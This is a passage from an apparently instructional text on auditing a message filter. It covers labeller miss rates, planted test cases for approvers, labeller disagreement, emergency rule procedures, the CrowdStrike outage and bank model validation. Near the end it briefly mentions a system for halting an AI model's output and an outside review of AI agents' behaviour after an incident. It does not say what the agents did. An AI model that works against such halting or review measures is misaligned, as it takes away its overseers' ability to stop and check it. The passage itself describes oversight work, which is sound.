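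This can distort a filter's measured miss rate if reviewers label flagged and passed messages in separate queues. In the running example, about a third of flagged messages are harmful, compared with one in 2,490 passed ones. Suppose labellers overlook 12% of the harmful messages in the flagged queue and 30% in the passed queue. They would recognize 1,408 of the 1,600 harmful messages that the filter caught and, if they read every passed message, 280 of the 400 that it missed. The measured miss rate would be

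$$\frac{280}{1{,}408+280}\approx16.6\%$$

although the true rate is 20%. A single mixed queue would remove the difference between the two kinds of message. Adding known harmful messages to the queue would keep labellers alert and show how many they miss, as long as the audit lead removes those messages before calculating the miss rate.

Approvers face the same difficulty if nearly every proposal they see is sound. An operator could occasionally send them a deliberately flawed proposal, such as one whose test reuses the tuning sample, to see whether they reject it.

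### Disagreement between labellers

Even careful experts disagree about borderline cases. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 pathologists each examined slides from 60 biopsies. The researchers compared their diagnoses with those that three specialists had agreed on after discussion. The pathologists matched the specialists on 96% of invasive cancers and 87% of benign samples, but on only 48% of samples with atypia, a category in between. Before their discussion, the three specialists had all agreed in only 75% of cases.

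Threshold changes depend heavily on cases like these. In the acceptance test, the improvement came from nine messages that scored between 0.75 and 0.80. If another labeller considered three of them harmless, the estimated benefit would fall from 180 messages a day to about 120. The approver should see both labellers' results, because a single settled label doesn't show how much the decision depends on the labeller.

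More labellers can reduce random disagreement, but not a consistent split over, say, aggressive sales messages, which calls for a clearer policy.

### When attacks change within hours

An obvious objection is that this process takes too long. Just collecting the two samples of 100 harmful messages takes about 50 days. If a new scam sends 400 messages a day and the filter catches none of them, 20,000 get through in that time. With an emergency rule deployed three hours after the scam started, about 50 would get through.

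The objection is right about the full chain, because nobody should spend seven weeks collecting evidence against a scam that reviewers can already recognize. But rapid changes can do great damage too. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update to help its software detect new attacks on Windows computers. A bug in the company's validation software had let a faulty file through. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million devices. Withdrawing the file didn't repair most of the machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike said it would release such updates in stages in future, so that a fault would reach fewer customers.

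An operator can make a temporary change immediately and have someone independent check it afterwards. The Federal Reserve accepts something similar for banks, allowing that an urgent business need may require a bank to use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

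For the message filter, an emergency procedure could work like this:

1. The duty operator and one other person approve a narrow rule aimed at the new scam.
2. The rule applies to a small share of traffic for the first hour, and then to all of it.
3. Within two days, labellers who can't see the verdicts read 200 messages that only the new rule flagged, mixed in with other messages.
4. The rule expires after a week unless someone who didn't write it approves an extension.

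The check is quick because it doesn't depend on harmful messages turning up in a random sample. If 190 of the 200 messages are scams, the rule is right about 95% of the time, with a confidence interval from 91% to 98%. This doesn't show how many scam messages the rule misses, so the random audit has to continue as usual.

The expiry date matters because people easily forget temporary rules once the emergency is over. But the scam may return the day after the rule lapses, so the operator needs to schedule the independent check well before the deadline. The operator should also count how many changes go through the emergency procedure, because if half of them do, the ordinary chain no longer controls much.

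Sometimes the fastest response is to stop the system without changing the filter. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, not counting the time it takes to notice the problem and make that decision. A message service could similarly hold all mail from a suspicious group of senders. Stopping something doesn't require evidence that a new threshold is better, so one person can reasonably have the power to do it while others investigate.

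The later check also takes time and money. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes how METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, reviewed the behaviour of AI agents in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. They planned two days on site but needed six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. Checking a rule against one scam would be far cheaper, but the operator still needs to arrange the labellers and the budget before an emergency. Otherwise, someone will probably keep extending the temporary rule without ever testing it.
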